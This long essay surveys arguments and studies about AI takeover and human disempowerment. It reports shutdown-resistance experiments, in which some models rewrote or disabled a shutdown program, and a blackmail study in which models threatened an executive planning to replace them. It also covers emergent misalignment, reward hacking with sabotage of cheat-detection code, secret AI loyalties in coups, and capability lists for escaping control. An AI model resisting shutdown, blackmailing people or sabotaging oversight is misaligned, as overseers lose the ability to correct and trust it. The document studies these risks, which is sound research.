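Much of the older writing on AI risk assumes an AI with a decisive strategic advantage. Such an AI could take over easily and in many ways, so its chance of success, *p*, is close to 1 and what it would lose by failing hardly matters. Its scruples also matter less, because an AI that won't lie may find a plan that involves no lying, or nothing it counts as lying. Whether it takes over then depends mostly on whether it would get even slightly more of what it wants by ruling the world. For example, Bostrom imagined an AI that is told to make a single paperclip and takes over the world to make extra sure that it has succeeded.

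The argument for power-seeking gets much stronger as takeover gets easier. Carlsmith finds it disturbingly plausible that, if progress were very fast, the first superintelligence would have an advantage that made takeover easy. He doesn't think this is obvious, because slightly weaker AI systems would already be improving security and watching for trouble. He is more worried that people would then depend on those systems. If they joined a takeover attempt, or separately stopped cooperating with people at about the same time, humans could lose control even if no single AI could take over alone.

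### Barnett's objection that compromise may pay better

Carlsmith had set out much the same framework in an earlier forum post. In the discussion of that post, the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued that a takeover can be easy and still not be worth it. An AI could work within the law, trade with people and get very rich, then buy all the paperclips it wanted. Its choice depends on how much more it would gain by force, and Barnett thinks this difference may shrink as AI becomes more powerful. If the gain is small, even a small drawback is enough to deter it. In the inequality, *C* may rise along with *p*.

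Barnett also thinks the usual argument proves too much. If powerful agents with different values always had reason to overthrow each other, there would have been far more attempts in history. Almost no one on Earth shares all his values, yet the rest of the world, which could easily overpower him, has left him alone.

This is a good objection to the idea that different values are enough to cause conflict. But it assumes that people need each other and are roughly equal in strength. Laws protect Barnett partly because nobody could run the economy alone. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025, discussed below) argues that deals last while neither side can be sure of winning, and that an AI might keep a deal only until it no longer had to. It points to the many species that humans have driven to extinction without meaning to.

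Another commenter doubted that cooperation would be worth much to an AI whose values had nothing in common with ours. If *C* were 0.05 in the starting example, the AI would gain from trying if its chance of success were above 5 per cent. The disagreement is partly about how much people would let an AI have. Someone who expects AI systems to own property and keep what they earn will give *C* a much higher value than someone who expects companies to delete them when the next model is ready.

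Barnett was talking about violent or unlawful takeovers. He accepts that people might hand over control peacefully and thinks that would be much less bad.

### A scientist without goals

If goals make a powerful AI scientist dangerous, one solution is to build one without goals. AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues have proposed such a design, called Scientist AI. They say that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, ways to act on the world, and goals. Their design keeps the intelligence, removes the goals, and limits the system's actions to giving probabilities.

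It has two parts. A *world model* proposes theories to explain the data and gives more weight to those that are simple and fit well. An *inference machine* takes a question and returns the probability of an answer, averaged over the theories. If two theories explain the evidence equally well and only one predicts that a drug is toxic, the system should report a substantial risk instead of relying on one theory.

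Ordinary language models learn by predicting what people write, and what people write reflects their goals. Scientist AI would treat the sentence "this drug is safe" as something somebody wrote, and would estimate separately whether the drug is safe. Its designers hope that it would then learn to explain human ambition and deceit without picking them up. It would also keep no memory between questions, so it couldn't pursue a plan from one to the next.

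Yudkowsky thought that science was dangerous for an AI to do partly because it involves planning experiments. Bengio and colleagues reply that a system can choose experiments by calculating how much each would reduce its uncertainty. Suppose a battery fails because of either heat or an impurity, and the two explanations are equally likely. Heating an impure sample is uninformative if it would fail under either explanation, but heating a pure one could settle the question. The system doesn't need to want either answer to make this calculation, and people would carry out the experiment. This makes it more plausible that an AI could be good at science without seeking power, although researchers have so far tried the underlying methods only on fairly small problems.

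#### How goals might return

A system that only answers questions can still affect the world. If it predicts that a bank will fail, customers may take out their money and make the prediction true. Training it to be accurate over the long run could increase this risk, because it could improve its accuracy by making the world more predictable. The designers would therefore train it on a fixed set of data and ask it what would happen if nobody saw its answer.

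They also argue that a theory with a hidden agenda would be longer than one without. Each extra *bit* of description (a single yes-or-no choice) halves a theory's starting probability in their scheme, so ten extra bits make it 1,024 times less likely. This is reassuring only if the agenda doesn't help to explain the data, and Bengio and colleagues say the problem needs more research.

#### Would people turn it into an agent?

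A more practical worry is that people want agents. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that systems that only answer questions will lose out to systems that act. A company whose staff must read each answer and act on it is slower than one whose AI does the job itself. An agent can also become more capable by choosing what to look up, what to try and what to learn from. On this view, companies will build agents even if nobody intends harm, because customers will buy the more useful product.

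Turning Scientist AI into an agent wouldn't take much skill. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a user could do it by asking what someone should do to reach a goal, following the answer, reporting the result and asking again. They also acknowledge that competition between companies and countries favours AI that acts on its own.

They reply that Scientist AI could make agents safer as well as replace some of them. Before an agent acted, the system would estimate the chance of harm and block the action if the risk was too high. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch. The system forecasts the consequences, and other, partly independent controls check them too. Bengio and his colleagues also hope governments will agree on limits more easily if they can have most of AI's benefits without the most dangerous kind of AI.

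This answers the claim that such a system would be useless, but it doesn't remove the competitive pressure. A company could gain speed by switching the check off, and a rival could leave it out from the start. The design is also risky for its developer because, as *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) notes, approaches that aim at guaranteed safety tend to differ greatly from the standard way of training leading models. Bengio's group says that laws and treaties would also be needed.

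#### A proof with conditions

By July 2026 the group had a formal safety argument. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proves an upper limit on the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor, the part of the system that gives probabilities. The limit is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among all those with a similar level of error before training, multiplied by how many times more common training could make dangerous ones.

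Suppose, using invented numbers, that one in ten billion is dangerous and that training makes dangerous ones at most a thousand times as common. Then the chance of getting a dangerous one is at most one in ten million.

Bengio and colleagues expect both numbers to be small. A serious catastrophe would require the Predictor to underestimate harm repeatedly and in a coordinated way, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. Their training would also never reward a Predictor for what happens after people use its answers, so the training would not directly favour a schemer over an honest system that makes ordinary mistakes.

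Nobody has measured either number for a real system, and the step that separates what people claim from what is true is so far only a list of requirements. The proof also doesn't cover misuse of the Predictor, agents built around it, or interactions between several Predictors. The argument has become more precise since 2025, but the theorem applies only if people don't turn the Predictor into an agent, and Branwen argued that they will.

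### Experiments on shutdown

Companies increasingly sell AI agents, and since 2025 researchers have tested whether these agents behave as instrumental convergence predicts. Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research asked models to solve simple math problems on a computer. Partway through, the models were told that the computer would shut down if they went on to the next problem. They could find the shutdown program, and some rewrote or disabled it so that they could finish.

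*Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs* (2026) reports more than 100,000 trials with 13 models. The rate at which models interfered with shutdown varied enormously, reaching 97 per cent in the worst case even when the instructions explicitly told them to allow it. Small changes in wording made a big difference. Surprisingly, models were less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the part of the prompt that developers use for their most important rules.

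Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that the models were confused about priorities. The models had been told to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, but not which mattered more. When the researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro that allowing the shutdown came first, even if that left the task unfinished, it stopped resisting.

That is strong evidence that Gemini had no fixed determination to stay on. It is weaker evidence against instrumental convergence, which doesn't predict that an AI will value survival for its own sake. An AI that disables the shutdown program to finish its mathematics is doing what the argument predicts, on a tiny scale. The reassuring interpretation is that the model was trying to do what its user wanted and guessed wrong, and the worrying one is that training has taught it to finish tasks and treat instructions as obstacles. The 97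 per cent figure, for an explicit instruction, fits the worrying interpretation better, but the effect of a clearer prompt fits the reassuring one, and the reasons may differ between models.

### Blackmail in an invented company

In June 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a study of 16 models from several developers. Each model managed email at an imaginary company and had a goal, such as promoting American competitiveness. The emails then showed that the company was changing direction, that an executive planned to replace the model that afternoon, and that this executive was having an affair.

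Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96 per cent of trials, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. In other versions of the study, some models acted against the company when its aims conflicted with theirs, even though nobody had threatened to replace them. Telling the models not to do such things reduced the harmful behaviour but didn't eliminate it.

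In Carlsmith's terms, the AI in this scenario would gain almost nothing by cooperating and has a plan that will probably work. The scenario also shows why weak social skills aren't complete protection, since an AI that knows someone's secret needs little social skill to blackmail them.

But the researchers built the scenario to leave the model few other ways to protect its goal, and a model may recognise a story that is heading for blackmail and continue it. When Claude Opus 4 stated in its reasoning that the situation was real, it blackmailed the executive 55 per cent of the time, compared with 6.5 per cent when it said it was in a test. This counts against the idea that the model was only playing along with an obvious test. The experiment didn't measure how often such a situation would arise, and Anthropic knew of no case in ordinary use.

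In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at AISI criticized research on AI scheming more broadly. They compared it to the attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language, when scientists read too much into striking anecdotes and used too few controls. They wanted researchers to be careful with words like "wants" and to compare each scenario with similar ones that give the model no reason to misbehave. The shutdown experiments meet this standard better than the blackmail ones because the researchers who ran them varied the instructions systematically.

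### Narrow training that spreads

The imaginary scientist might seek power even if it had learned only science, because narrow technical training can change how a model behaves in other areas. Jan Betley and colleagues found this in 2025 when they trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security holes. When they then asked it open questions that had nothing to do with programming, it gave malicious answers about 20 per cent of the time, including that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no malicious answers to the same questions.

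The effect disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The code was the same, so the model had apparently generalized from the dishonesty, as though it had been trained to play a character who harms people. Researchers at OpenAI later found a pattern inside such models that corresponds to a villainous persona, and training on a few hundred harmless examples undid the change.

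Saying that AI should rule is much easier than trying to bring it about. An Anthropic study from November 2025 found behaviour closer to an attempt. The researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where cheating worked. Once it learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in other ways. When asked to help write a program to detect cheating, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 per cent of cases. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting prevented most of the other misbehaviour, although the model still cheated.

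These results make it harder to assume that an AI trained only on science would be harmless. Science offers many chances to cheat, such as by inventing data or choosing the analysis that gives the desired result, and a system rewarded for this might learn to misbehave outside science too. But the remedies took little effort, and a model that behaves badly in 12 per cent of cases isn't following a consistent plan.

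No model in the experiments sought power for years or across many unrelated tasks, as a takeover would presumably require. The experiments mostly found models that went too far to finish a job or protect a goal somebody had given them. That is also the most natural interpretation of why agents at OpenAI cooperated without permission in July 2026. People who expect a takeover can fairly reply that models with larger goals would go to greater lengths. A model that disables a shutdown program to finish ten sums might do the same to finish curing malaria if it were far more capable.

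## Disempowerment without a power-seeking AI

According to the by-product claim, an AI's science could cause people to lose power even if the AI did not seek it. Even an AI that cured malaria and let its owners switch it off whenever they liked could play a part in this. A small group might use the AI to seize control, people might hand over so many jobs and decisions that nobody needs their agreement any more, or discoveries might give many people great destructive power.

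The AI doesn't have to seek power in any of these cases, but its science alone isn't enough to disempower humanity. People supply the motive, and disempowerment also depends on something besides research.

| Route | Who supplies the motive | Who supplies the social skill | What else it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A coup | The people who want to rule | The same people, who have to get their AI into the army and the government | Machines that can do the work of soldiers and officials |
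| A gradual handover | Companies, governments and customers, who mostly want ordinary things | Salespeople, lobbyists and appealing AI products | AI that does most jobs better or more cheaply than people |
| Dangerous discoveries | Anyone who wants to cause destruction | Hardly anyone | Knowledge and materials that spread widely |

A coup would leave some humans in charge, so it isn't disempowerment as defined here unless something further happens. The gradual handover fits the definition best, but people disagree most about whether it could happen.

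### The scientists who built the atomic bomb

The Manhattan Project shows how a discovery can give power to the people who command the scientists. The physicist Leo Szilard realised in 1933 that a nuclear chain reaction might be possible, and in 1939 he helped write Albert Einstein's letter warning President Roosevelt about atomic bombs. In 1945, after Germany surrendered, Szilard tried to stop the United States from dropping the bomb on Japanese cities.

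In June a committee of scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, led by the physicist James Franck, sent the government what became known as the Franck Report. They warned that a surprise attack would start an arms race, because other countries would soon learn to make the bomb. They proposed first demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island. But four of the project's leading physicists, including Robert Oppenheimer, advised the government that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war, and that scientists had "no claim to special competence" in political and military problems.

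In July Szilard and 69 colleagues petitioned President Truman not to use the bomb unless the United States had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project for the army, held on to the petition until 1 August, five days before the United States bombed Hiroshima, and Truman apparently never saw it.

The petitioners understood the weapon better than almost anyone in the government, but the army had the bombs, the factories and the aircraft. The scientists also disagreed among themselves. When the laboratory polled 150 of them that July, 46 per cent wanted a military demonstration in Japan followed by another chance to surrender, and 15 per cent wanted the army to use the bomb in whatever way was most effective. Scientists had more success after the war, when they helped defeat a bill that would have given the military a large role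 in controlling atomic energy. They did this through persuasion, by lobbying politicians and talking to the public.

The comparison with AI fails in two ways, one that would make an AI harder to control than the physicists and one that would make it easier. The physicists designed the bomb but didn't run the factories or fly the planes. If an AI did all three, its commanders would have much less independent control over it. But Groves needed people who were willing to work for him, and the physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project in 1944 after learning that Germany had given up on building a bomb. A company whose AI objects to a project can retrain it or start a new copy that has no record of the objection.

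### A coup with few accomplices

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that AI could let a small group, or even one person, seize control of a country. Today, even dictators depend on other people, who can refuse to help. The table shows whose cooperation AI could make unnecessary.

| People a ruler needs today | How they can get in the way | What could replace them |
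|---|---|---|
| Soldiers | They refuse to fire | Robots and drones that obey one person |
| Officials | They resign or delay | AI that carries out the ruler's orders |
| Workers | They go on strike | AI and robots that keep the economy running |
| Weapons researchers | They tell the public | AI that does the research in secret |
| Close allies | They change sides | AI that gives advice and enforces decisions |

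In October 1973 President Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor who was investigating him. The attorney general resigned instead, and his deputy also refused. A third official carried out the order, but the resignations caused a public outcry, and Nixon resigned within a year. An AI official trained to put the president's orders first would have dismissed the prosecutor without protest.

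Davidson and colleagues describe three ways a leader could get this kind of help. A head of state could openly demand AI that obeys him. The head of an AI company could have its research systems build a secret loyalty into the next generation of AI, which would pass it on to later generations, including some that the army would eventually use. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to develop weapons, plan strategy and break into military systems. Plotters might not need to control the whole army, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from stepping in.

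The secret loyalty comes closest to a coup by science alone, because the AI mainly needs to be good at AI research. At present, creating one would take a lot of technical work, and somebody would probably notice. That protection would weaken if companies replaced most of their researchers with AI.

In the other cases, the leader still has to persuade people, but earlier. A president who wants robots that put his orders above the law has to get approval from generals, legislators and judges while they can still refuse. In one scenario in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a popular president installs obedient AI throughout the government despite resignations and media criticism, and the courts let him. He wouldn't have to persuade soldiers on the day of the coup because he had already overcome opposition to the AI. The best time to stop him is therefore while the government is still deciding what to buy.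 Davidson and colleagues recommend buying military AI from several suppliers and never letting one person direct enough of it to stage a coup.

AI could also make coups harder. If a country trained its military AI to refuse illegal orders, and the training worked, every copy would refuse, whereas a plotter can usually find some soldiers who will obey. But it is hard to specify what an AI should do when a president and a court disagree about what the law is, and a leader might exploit the confusion.

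The imaginary scientist could design weapons and improve AI, but it couldn't run a ministry or command troops. Davidson and colleagues assume AI that beats top experts at strategy, persuasion and hacking as well as weapons design, and robots that can fully replace soldiers. They don't estimate how many leaders would want to seize power, but they note that someone might start out wanting only a little more. The AI itself wouldn't need to seek power, since people could misuse even Scientist AI, which is designed to have no goals.

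A coup could eventually disempower everyone, including the people who staged it. The new rulers might set up AI systems to enforce their wishes far into the future. If nobody could change those systems after the rulers died, humanity would have lost control, even though the AI was only following orders. The AI might also betray the rulers, which would be a takeover by a power-seeking AI, though humans would have done much of the work. A commenter in the discussion of *AI-enabled coups* on the forum LessWrong argued that a human coup would make such a betrayal easier, because the plotters would have to trust their AI and couldn't easily use people to keep it in check.

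### Handing over control bit by bit

People might also lose control without anyone planning it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make an argument that goes roughly like this:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems need people's work.
2. AI will become better or cheaper than people at most of this work.
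3. Companies and countries that keep using people will lose to those that don't.
4. Once the systems no longer need people, they will have less reason to serve them, and people's votes and purchases will matter less too.
5. Losing influence in one area will make it harder to keep influence in the others.
6. So people could permanently lose control of their future, even if no AI tries to take it.

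Workers in the United States have received about 60 per cent of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70 per cent of the economy. Companies make what people want because people have wages to spend. If AI did the work, companies would have no reason to sell things to most people unless those people had another source of income.

Governments can't completely ignore their citizens, because they need them to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army. Some countries that live mainly on oil money depend less on their citizens and give them less say, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI profits to have a similar effect. Norway is a partial counterexample, since it earns a great deal from oil and is still a democracy. But it was already a democracy when it found the oil, and its people still work and pay taxes.

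Culture has also depended on people, so an idea that ruins everyone who believes it tends to die out with them. That limit would weaken if AI systems could create and spread ideas among themselves.

If governments made up for lost wages by taxing AI companies and giving the money to everyone, people would depend on the government for their income, but the government would no longer depend on them for taxes. David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, told 80,000 Hours that many citizens might become full-time activists, because the only way to get more money would be to convince the government that their group deserved it. People would therefore have to rely more on persuasion than before, while having less to bargain with.

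People can hand over decisions without being disempowered, just as a passenger can let a taxi driver choose the route and still get out. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence and have no realistic way to get it back. In the gradual scenario, people might keep the legal right to take a job back from AI, and someone might still ask for their consent. But they couldn't realistically refuse if they had forgotten how to do the job, or if taking it back would bankrupt the company.

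Science would cause only part of this disempowerment. The imaginary scientist would mainly put other scientists out of work, although its inventions, such as better robots, could replace many more people. The rest depends on AI that can manage offices, write laws and keep people company, and on customers choosing to use it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI working alone. If so, the early stages may look like ordinary inequality, in which people who use AI well get ahead of those who don't.

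#### Would anyone still be in charge?

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the coup report, doubts that everyone would lose power this way. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he points out that income from AI would go to its owners, who by default would be people. They could have AI invest their money, and governments could tax any income that AI systems earned for themselves. Some people would get extremely rich, even if most lost their influence.

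He also finds it hard to see how the leaders of the most powerful countries and AI companies would lose control if their AI was *aligned*, meaning that it did what they wanted. There might be only a few dozen of these leaders, and truthful AI advisers could warn them about what was happening and help them agree to stop it. Davidson guesses that everyone losing power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

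One reply is that someone can have formal power without real power. Britain collects taxes in the king's name, but he doesn't set them or decide how the government spends them. AI that served a government as an institution might leave the president in a similar position. But English kings didn't lose their power just by delegating work. Parliament's army defeated Charles I and had him executed, and James II fled during an invasion. So the history is better evidence that rulers can become figureheads than that they will do so without noticing.

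Another reply is that owning things protects people only while somebody enforces their property rights. A person living on investments also has more to lose from theft than a worker, who can earn more money afterward. And if AI produced most of what people read and watched, it could change what they want as well as supply it.

I find Davidson's own attempt to strengthen the argument more convincing than the version in which perfectly obedient AI leaves everyone powerless. He imagines about 20 leading AI companies and hundreds of smaller firms that adapt their products. Customers come to prefer AI that flatters them and plays down long-term risks, and people who insist on the truth become a shrinking minority. The AI manipulates people because manipulation sells, and it has no plan to rule them. It isn't properly aligned, though, so the story fits Davidson's view that gradual disempowerment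 depends on some misalignment.

Like Carlsmith, he thinks people could notice and correct such a problem, and he adds that AI could help them. But people would need to act early, because Kulveit and colleagues expect voting, striking and changing suppliers to stop working as ways to correct it.

#### Would people resist?

Petr Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) argues that scenarios of gradual disempowerment portray people as far too passive. He says they include feedback that makes the process worse but omit feedback that would slow it, such as protests and political movements. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly to win rules on the use of AI. Jedlička expects AI to threaten many highly skilled workers, who may be better at organising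 than earlier protesters.

He also doubts that every country would go the same way. The European Union has stricter AI laws and stronger worker protections than the United States, and China's government can control how companies use AI. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that countries that hold back may fall behind, so restraint would work only if the most powerful countries agreed to it.

Jedlička gives good reasons to expect people to resist, but he doesn't show that they would succeed. The machine-breakers had little lasting effect on the use of machines. Strikes work when an employer needs the strikers, and protests are harder to ignore when soldiers might join them. If AI were to replace both workers and soldiers, people would have to resist before that happened, when most of them might still be enjoying cheaper goods and better services.

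### Destructive discoveries in many hands

Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (helpful) or grey (both helpful and harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity can't put a ball back because it has no reliable way to forget a discovery.

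Bostrom hypothesises that if technology keeps advancing, it will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes in certain ways. At present, governments can't reliably stop individuals from secretly breaking the law, and no authority can make all countries cooperate. People's motives also vary widely, and at least a few people would destroy civilisation if they could.

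Bostrom's best-known example starts from Szilard's discovery. Atomic bombs turned out to need rare materials and enormous factories, so only governments could build them. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made one from ordinary materials. Everybody, including people who wanted to destroy cities, would then have had the power that went to Truman and Groves.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that each person able to use such a weapon has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in any year, independently of the others. The chance that somebody uses it in a given year is about 1 per cent if 10,000 people can, and 63 per cent if a million can. None of them has to lead a movement or persuade anyone, so this route requires the least social skill.

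But people would still have to spread the knowledge, and somebody would have to make the weapon. The failures of Aum Shinrikyo, and of novices who got little clear benefit from AI in the laboratory, suggest that making one can be hard even for people with information or a strong motive. That difficulty would no longer protect people if an AI designed a weapon that was much easier to make, or if automated laboratories accepted any order.

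AI could also speed up the draws from the urn. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI could produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. They imagine recent history happening ten times as fast, so that the 13-day Cuban Missile Crisis would have been over in 31 hours. Faster scientific discovery wouldn't by itself make governments think or negotiate ten times as fast.

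Faster science could produce defences too, such as better vaccines. Whether they would arrive in time depends on the technology, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect progress to speed up less in fields that need slow experiments. Bostrom considers it an open question whether the urn contains a black ball, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it doesn't.

Even if Bostrom is right, the result might be a catastrophe but not disempowerment. He counts civilisation as devastated if at least 15 per cent of the world's population dies, now about 1.2 billion people, or if the world economy shrinks by more than half for over a decade. The survivors of either disaster could still govern themselves and rebuild. They would be disempowered only if they permanently lost that ability, for example because the damage was too great to recover from.

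People could also lose power through efforts to prevent the catastrophe. Bostrom considers an extreme form of surveillance in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and AI alerts human officers when someone seems to be making a weapon. He recognises that such a system could help a tyrant. Setting it up worldwide would take a great deal of persuasion or force, and anyone who later wanted to remove it would have to organise while the people in charge watched.

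## Which combinations of abilities would suffice

A dictator who uses AI to seize a country supplies the ambition and much of the social skill, but an AI attempting a takeover for its own ends would have to supply both itself or find substitutes. Since Bostrom and Carlsmith listed abilities that bring power, several groups have published lists of what an AI would need to escape human control. These lists overlap a good deal but differ about science, and nobody has shown that any of them is complete.

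### What the published lists include

Two of the lists come from an international review of AI risks that Yoshua Bengio chairs. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) lists ten abilities that, in certain combinations, might let an AI undermine human control. One is "general R&D", the ability to do research and develop technology in many fields, which is almost exactly what the imaginary scientist is good at.

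The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) has a shorter table of seven abilities. It no longer includes general research, AI development or hacking, although the text still mentions the last two. Persuasion and deception are still there. The table is only a selection, so the change doesn't mean that experts now consider science unnecessary.

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane and colleagues, 2023) gives another list, of nine dangerous abilities. Science appears in it mainly under weapons, because an AI might make discoveries that lead to new weapons. In January 2026, two campaign groups, PauseAI and the Existential Risk Observatory, used the list to build TakeOverBench, a website that tracks how AI models score on tests of these abilities.

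*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes an AI in broader terms, by its capability, autonomy, access to the outside world, persistence and strategic competence, and also considers how weak the safeguards around it are.

| Ability | 2025 report | 2026 report | TakeOverBench | *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General science | Yes | No | Only for weapons | As one kind of capability |
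| AI research | Yes | Only in the text | Yes | Only as something that could increase the risk |
| Strategy | As part of acting autonomously | As part of acting autonomously | Yes, including political strategy | Yes |
| Persuasion | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only as communication, one kind of capability |
| Deception | Yes | Yes | Yes | No separate heading |
| Cyber skills | Yes | Only in the text | Yes | No separate heading |
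| Replication (making copies of itself and keeping them running) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Persistence, which needn't involve copying |

Both safety reports and TakeOverBench also include *situational awareness*, an AI's ability to use information about itself and its circumstances, such as whether somebody is testing it.

The table seems to favour the critics who say that knowledge isn't enough, since persuasion and deception appear as separate abilities in three of the four lists and general science in only one. But the two safety reports are about *loss of control*, in which an AI operates outside anyone's control and people can't regain control or could do so only at enormous cost. An AI could achieve that without ruling anybody. The 2025 report points out that computer viruses have long been able to spread almost irreversibly without making the internet collapse.

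To escape its owners, an AI has to hide its plans, break into other computers and copy itself. Disempowering humanity would also require it to defeat the people who pursue it, and it might use new technology to do so. The absence of science from the 2026 table is therefore only weak evidence that a takeover wouldn't require it.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) gives another list of abilities, which includes persuasion, hacking, AI research, and earning or seizing money and computing power without human help. Money is a useful addition because an AI that can pay people may not need to be good at persuading them.

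### Why experts don't agree on the combination

The 2025 report says experts don't know exactly which combinations of abilities, if any, would let an AI undermine human control. The 2026 report says experts "do not agree on exactly what combination or level of capabilities would be required".

Which abilities would suffice depends on where people put the AI. The 2026 report lists three things that matter about an AI's surroundings: how important the systems it works with are, what it can reach, and what it has permission to do. Permission can take the place of an ability. For example, an AI that already runs a power grid could cut off the electricity without hacking anything, whereas a chatbot that answers questions about parcels would have a great deal to do first.

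Safeguards matter in the same way. If people get better at monitoring AI, perhaps with the help of other AI, an AI will need greater abilities to disempower humanity, so a combination that would have been enough in 2026 might not be enough in 2030. But if companies hand over more of their work to AI, weaker abilities might become enough.

The abilities would also have to work together in the right order, for a long time and outside the laboratory. In February 2026 the report judged that existing systems could not do this. That judgement seems slightly out of date since OpenAI's agents cooperated without authorisation in July. However, the agents weren't trying to gain power over people, and OpenAI contained them.

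#### How good is good enough?

The lists name abilities but don't establish how much of each an AI would need. Planning is the only one with even a suggested number. TakeOverBench first gave full marks for planning to an AI with a time horizon of eight hours, as METR measures it. In the discussion of *Releasing TakeOverBench.com*, a commenter replied that METR's working lower bound was 40 hours, then softened this to an initial guess at a warning threshold.

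The commenter didn't know METR's exact reasoning but pointed out that people can't really start a viable company with a plan that takes only about a week of work. An AI with such a short horizon would need large advantages elsewhere to take over. The website adopted the 40-hour figure within days. On that scale, a horizon of 16 hours scores 40 per cent, but nobody knows whether an AI that scored 100 per cent could take over. The website's creators acknowledge that they don't know where the danger thresholds are, and that researchers have done little serious work on how a takeover would happen.

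Some of the tests also measure the abilities poorly. TakeOverBench's *Benchmarks* uses a forecasting test to measure political strategy, although predicting the result of an election is much easier than winning it. It has no test for deception. In April 2026 its scores for persuasion and self-copying were 13 months old, which is a long time in AI.

### Different routes need different abilities

TakeOverBench describes four ways an AI might take over and lists the abilities each would require. The scenario with weapons of mass destruction requires seven, and the one that depends on persuasion requires six. If several AIs already hold powerful positions, they need only three to take over together: long-term planning, situational awareness and political strategy. Scientific ability is not on this last list. Human plotters have seized power without inventing anything, and an AI that runs a ministry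 may be able to do the same.

The remaining scenario has only one ability on its list, AI development. In it, an AI improves itself quickly and gains abilities that people can't control. Of all the lists, this one comes closest to the idea that science alone would be enough, although it involves only one kind of science.

But the list is short because it covers only the start of the process. An AI that improved itself would still need to plan, hide and perhaps persuade people when it tried to take control. The scenario assumes that research would provide those abilities along the way. The 2025 report does say that AI development can enable other abilities, but listing it alone doesn't answer the hard question of whether it would provide all of them.

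TakeOverBench's *AI takes over using persuasion and manipulation* claims that such a takeover becomes possible once AI has the abilities listed on the page. This is a modest claim, because an AI with those abilities would still have to overcome any defenses against it.

### What AI companies watch for

AI companies have to decide which abilities to test before they release a model, so their safety policies show what they think an AI would need to cause serious harm. They have given different answers about whether persuasion is one of those abilities.

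The trial version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked four risks: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. OpenAI removed persuasion in April 2025. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that the company would handle persuasion through its rules for how models should behave, limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations into misuse.

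OpenAI now tracks an ability only if the risk meets five criteria:

- People can describe a plausible way for it to cause severe harm.
- Tests can measure it.
- The harm would be severe, which means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.
- The harm would be new, in the sense that nobody could have caused it in the same way with older tools.
- The harm would be immediate or impossible to put right.

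The announcement doesn't specify which of these criteria persuasion failed to meet, but the last seems most likely. People can correct a false belief, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that the effect of a conversation with an AI mostly fades within months. But this reasoning applies better to slanted political messages than to takeover. If an AI persuades an engineer to give it access to other computers, the engineer may be unable to undo the mistake, even after recognising it.

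OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) still partly covers persuasion, through a second group of abilities that the company studies but doesn't track as closely. One is carrying out a long series of actions without human direction, including tricking people when necessary. Another is undermining safeguards, which includes deception. If a model reaches a high level in one of the tracked areas and also has these abilities, OpenAI plans to require stronger evidence that its safeguards would work. In effect, the company treats social skill as making other abilities more dangerous.

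#### Thresholds for research

OpenAI tracks AI capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, but it has no threshold for scientific ability in general. It expects some of AI's greatest benefits to come from science and engineering, so a general threshold would flag many of the models it most wants to build.

The policy has two levels for each tracked area. A model reaches the High level in self-improvement if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them an excellent mid-career engineer as an assistant would have helped in 2024. It reaches the Critical level if it can fully automate AI research. OpenAI would conclude this if an AI research scientist outperformed people, or if progress continued at five times its 2024 speed for several months. At that speed, an improvement as large as the one from OpenAI's o1 model to o3 would take about four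 weeks.

If a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI's policy is to stop developing it until the company has worked out adequate safeguards. OpenAI says new abilities could appear faster than people could notice and deal with the risks, including losing control of the AI. TakeOverBench's self-improvement scenario relies on similar reasoning.

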